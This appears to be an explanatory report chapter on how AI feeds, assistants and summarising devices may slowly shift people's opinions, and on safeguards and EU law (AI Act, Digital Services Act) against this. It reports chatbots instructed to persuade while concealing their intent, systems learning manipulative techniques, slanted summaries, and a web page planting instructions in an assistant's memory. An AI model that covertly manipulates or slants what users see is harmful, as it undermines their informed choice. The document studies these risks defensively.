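The same reasoning limits how much influence could have gone unnoticed. The largest effect consistent with the covert-argument experiment is 0.12 SD in eight weeks. If it added up steadily, it would reach nearly 8 SD in ten years. A 100-point scale on which answers have a standard deviation of 25 points is only 4 SD wide, so people would notice a shift that large without an experiment. If a tenth of the shift faded every week, it would level off at about 0.21 SD, which is easy to overlook in daily life but which an experiment with 400 people per group could readily detect.

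An effect that stays very small can escape detection indefinitely, and may still matter in a close election. An effect can grow large and stay hidden only if researchers have no suitable comparison, which could happen if nearly everybody is exposed to the same influence.

Suppose almost every resident of Ines's country uses assistants that are slightly unenthusiastic about buses, and average support for bus lanes falls by 0.6 SD in five years. Pollsters would easily see the fall, but they couldn't tell whether the assistants caused it, because roadworks, fuel prices or a run of unpopular mayors could explain it equally well. Comparing heavy users with light ones would help only a little. If the lightest users spend an hour a day with an assistant and the heaviest spend two, the comparison measures only the effect of the extra hour, and heavy users probably differ in other ways too. The few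 people who don't use an assistant would still hear the same opinions from colleagues who do.

Fox News's influence was easier to study because the channel reached some towns years before others, so researchers could compare them. When a company updates its assistant for everyone on the same day, there is no group without the update to compare against. Researchers would have a better chance with a personalised feed, because it influences different people in different ways. But they would have to know who was influenced in which way, and on a closed platform that information is in the company's logs.

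## What could reveal or limit slow influence

Many safeguards against manipulation work by exposing a lie, a hidden motive or a harmful post, but slow influence may involve none of these. Suppose Ines's feed moves her view of bus lanes by 0.125 points a week, every post is accurate, and nobody at the company meant to change it. To help her, a safeguard would have to detect or weaken an influence that is unintended and small on any given day.

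### Safeguards for feeds

A company could keep a random group of users off a new algorithm for years and compare them with everyone else. This group, often called a holdout, can reveal unintended influence because the comparison doesn't depend on knowing why people changed. Large platforms also have enough users to detect tiny effects. If a platform with 100 million users kept 1% of them on the old algorithm, and a tenth of those answered a survey, it could compare 100,000 people with 100,000 on the new one, which is enough to detect a difference of about 0.013 standard deviations.

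To catch changes the survey doesn't cover, the company could also show both groups the same random selection of posts for a day and compare what they clicked on. A difference in clicks would suggest the two groups had come to like different things, although it might partly reflect what each had grown tired of.

A holdout group that stays on the old algorithm can't reveal an influence that the old and new algorithms share. Holdouts also leave some people without improvements. Martin reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) that TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A company could give safety changes to everyone and withhold only other changes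 from the control group, but it would learn less about whether the safety changes worked.

Companies could also forecast how a new algorithm will change people's preferences. They would use past records to model how preferences respond to posts, run the algorithm on simulated users, and compare the result with a baseline such as the current feed. This could catch unintended shifts before they affect real users.

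However, the model would have to be extremely accurate. Ines's shift of 0.125 points a week is about 0.018 points a day. If the model were wrong by 0.01 points a day, always in the same direction, the error would add up to only 0.3 points in a month's test but 3.7 points over a year, more than half the size of her real shift in that time. It is also hard to tell from past records whether a system was learning people's preferences or changing them, as *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* points out.

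Engineers can alter what the algorithm maximises so that it has no incentive to change people. Carroll and colleagues did this in simulation with penalties that reduced engagement by about 30%. But the algorithm can still change people as a side effect. If posts against bus lanes happen to get more replies, a ranking model that rewards replies will show Ines more of them.

Platforms could also give more weight to what people say they want and less to how long they watch. This should reduce accidental spirals, since people often watch things they wouldn't ask for. It would help Ines less once her wishes had changed, because she might then ask for posts against bus lanes herself.

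Letting users choose their own ranking has had little effect so far. EU law requires TikTok to offer a feed that isn't personalised, but an official quoted in the Hungarian news report *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (Világgazdaság, 2026) says only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it. People who haven't noticed an influence have little reason to switch. On X, people who switch to the chronological feed still follow the accounts the algorithm led them to.

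The second feed may be more useful as a check. If Ines opened both feeds once a month, she might see that the ranking in her usual one shows her far more posts about bus lanes, but she couldn't tell from this whether the ranking had influenced her.

### Checking a device's record

Both summaries of Ines's disagreement with Dev were accurate, so someone could detect a slant only by comparing them with the recording. One comparison would prove little, because any short summary leaves out most of a conversation.

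Comparing hundreds of remarks in the summaries with the recordings could reveal even a small, unintended slant. Suppose half of the remarks about Ines's work in the recordings are critical, but 55% of those in the summaries are. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 780 remarks from the summaries. At three remarks per daily summary, collecting them would take almost nine months. Another program could make the comparison, though it might have the same slant.

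Recordings also contain other people's voices. In California, recording a confidential conversation generally requires everyone's consent. Someone who agrees to a summary may still not want the audio kept for years. Storing the audio on Ines's own computer would keep it from the company, but a thief could still steal it or a court could order her to hand it over.

A device can mark which sentences its software wrote and which are quotations. Ines would then know that "Dev criticised your schedule" is a paraphrase. Since August 2026, EU rules have required machine-readable marks on AI-generated or AI-edited content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But a mark doesn't show what a summary left out, and in the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, labels didn't stop people from misremembering AI-edited pictures.

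A log can show when someone altered a stored record. To make the log itself hard to alter unnoticed, software can give each entry a short fingerprint calculated from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry then changes its fingerprint and every later one. If Ines keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint where the company can't reach it, a program can check whether the history still matches.

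Such a log would show if a summary had been rewritten. If it also recorded where each entry came from, it could show which web page had planted an instruction in an assistant's memory, as in the cases Microsoft found. But it wouldn't show that a summary had been slanted from the start.

### Dated notes

People can keep dated notes of their own opinions, which are better evidence of change than memory. Notes can reveal a change whether or not anyone intended it, but one note a year isn't enough to detect a small shift. If Ines's mood moves her rating of bus lanes by about 5 points from day to day, the difference between a rating today and one next year will typically be off by about 7 points, which could hide a shift of 6.5 points. If she instead rates them on ten separate days now and ten next year, and compares the averages, the typical error falls to about 2.2 points.

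Ines should put the first ratings away, because seeing them might tempt her to repeat them. She should keep them where her assistant can't edit or summarise them. The main weakness is that she has to choose the questions in advance, and she may not think to ask about bus lanes. Broader questions, such as whom she trusts or how she likes to spend a free evening, might reveal more changes.

Even a clear change in her ratings won't show what caused it. She may have turned against bus lanes because of her feed or because she now drives to work. If she also wrote down her reasons, she can at least check whether she has since learned anything that counts against them.

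### Telling people about a persuader

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also required chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this protects people. Just before the rule took effect, 1,500 British adults rated their support for a policy before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for it. The researchers used 60 policies on which an earlier study had found AI relatively persuasive. They presented the chat as outreach from a campaign for the policy, and instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts without revealing that it was trying to persuade.

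| What participants saw | People | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 509 | 12.6 |
| A label stating that the content was AI-generated | 494 | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's persuasive intent and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The plain label had little effect, and the researchers could rule out one of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the participants who saw only the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, so they had noticed it. It probably told them nothing new, since at least 98% of people knew they had talked to an AI even without a label.

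The fuller disclosure gave the chatbot's position, its method and its instruction to hide its goal. People who read it argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. Because they saw all three together, the experiment can't show which one made the difference.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a more general warning can work too. They ran two experiments in which chatbots tried to change Americans' political views. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. Some participants first read a short warning that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively.

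Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This made no detectable difference, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Trust in AI in general fell by less than 1 point on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance.

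Both studies suggest that people resist more when they have a reason to suspect a motive, which a plain AI label doesn't give them. Giving people such a reason may not work as well for purchases. A warning and labels made only a small difference in Salvi and colleagues' bookselling experiment, and disclosing the bank's interest made no difference in the index-fund experiment.

These warnings work better for a known persuader than for unplanned drift. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could reveal the chatbot's instructions because they had written them. Nobody instructed Ines's feed to turn her against bus lanes, so an honest disclosure would reveal only that it ranks posts by predicted clicks and replies. A general warning would still be true, but she wouldn't learn from it which subject to be careful about.

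The participants also read their warnings shortly before a single conversation, whereas Ines might see the same warning thousands of times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effect may weaken as people get used to a disclosure. If a warning permanently halved each weekly push, and none of the shift faded, her opinion would still move 6.5 points, but over two years instead of one.

Disclosure could do more against an owner who deliberately biases a feed or an assistant, provided the owner tells the truth. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a model. Those rules require advertisements to name their sponsors and explain any targeting that uses personal data, but they don't cover chatbots.

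### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers selling, supplying or using such a system, but only if three further conditions all hold and a plausible causal link connects them. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets each condition. These guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

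The first condition is that the technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example by flashing images too quickly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, often by exploiting a bias or weakness. A technique can count as manipulative even if people notice it but can't resist it. Deceptive techniques use false or misleading information.

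The Commission does not read "purposefully" as requiring that a person intend the manipulation. A system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' simulations did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban can apply without intention to manipulate. However, the Commission excludes manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions against likely significant harm. A shift that is a side effect of ranking posts by predicted replies might well fall under this exclusion.

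The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they wouldn't otherwise have made. The Commission requires a substantial impact and excludes minor influence.

Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone. The main kinds of harm are physical, psychological, financial and economic. The Commission recognises that psychological harm may build up without being obvious at first, and it includes cumulative effects among the factors for judging severity. A likely harm doesn't have to appear by any particular time.

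Accumulation therefore counts towards harm, but it is less clear whether many minor influences can add up to a material distortion. A regulator looking at any single week would find that Ines's opinion had moved by an eighth of a point. Even if the regulator added up several years of these shifts, it would still have to show that a banned technique caused the overall change, and that what she did as a result was likely to cause significant harm.

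The ban is even less likely to cover the change in Omar's taste in music. In one of its examples, the Commission considers significant harm unlikely from a music service that detects listeners' moods and recommends suitable songs while avoiding too many depressing ones. It also treats personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if they use transparent algorithms and respect users' preferences and controls.

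Critics saw some of these gaps while the law was still a draft. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* warned that small changes in behaviour can add up to manipulation, and objected to the draft's focus on subliminal techniques. It also proposed counting lost time and lost autonomy as harms. The final Act covers more techniques, but the main kinds of harm the Commission lists include neither lost time nor lost autonomy.

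The Act was amended in July 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the changes added two prohibitions to Article 5, which took effect on 2 December. They cover systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), so neither concerns gradual influence.

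Companies that break the manipulation ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but enforcement has barely begun. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced that Denmark had completed its first inspections of prohibited AI practices, including in telemarketing. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal information requests in August 2026, but these concerned safety, security, copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. No regulator seems to have announced a fine under the manipulation ban.

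### Recommender duties under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to platforms' data and also regulates feeds directly. Online platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing them. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, assess the systemic risks their algorithms create, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.

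The duties to assess and reduce risks fit slow influence better than the AI Act's ban does. The Commission can enforce them without proving that a company used a manipulative technique or that any single post was harmful. On 6 November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken both duties (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (European Commission) describes an algorithm that recommends more of whatever users engage with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image.

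According to Martin, investigators focused on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. Officials said such videos could look harmless on their own but do damage when seen repeatedly. The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal company documents. They concluded that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

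The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on people's stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal and test its algorithm regularly, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. To detect slow influence, those tests would need to follow the same users for months or years.

TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). It can still challenge them or offer changes, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) reports that the Commission has accused TikTok of breaking EU rules five times but had not fined it by late November.

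One official said the investigation focused on mental health because the evidence was strongest there, according to Világgazdaság. Choosing a case this way is sensible, but it favours harms that researchers already know how to measure. A risk assessment covers only the risks somebody has thought of, so it would probably leave out a change in Ines's view of bus lanes.

Other cases have also involved recommender systems. In February 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding about TikTok's addictive design and called for changes to its recommender, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in July the Commission found Instagram and Facebook had broken the law, partly because of their personalised recommendations.

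The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September, would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals to recommend content to children. TikTok has also reached a settlement in Alabama, but EU officials said the settlement dealt less deeply with the recommender than their own case, according to Martin.

A start-up selling recording pendants would have too few users to fall under the Digital Services Act's strictest duties. The AI Act's ban on manipulation has no minimum number of users, so it could apply to a pendant, but only if the device met all of the ban's conditions, including significant harm.
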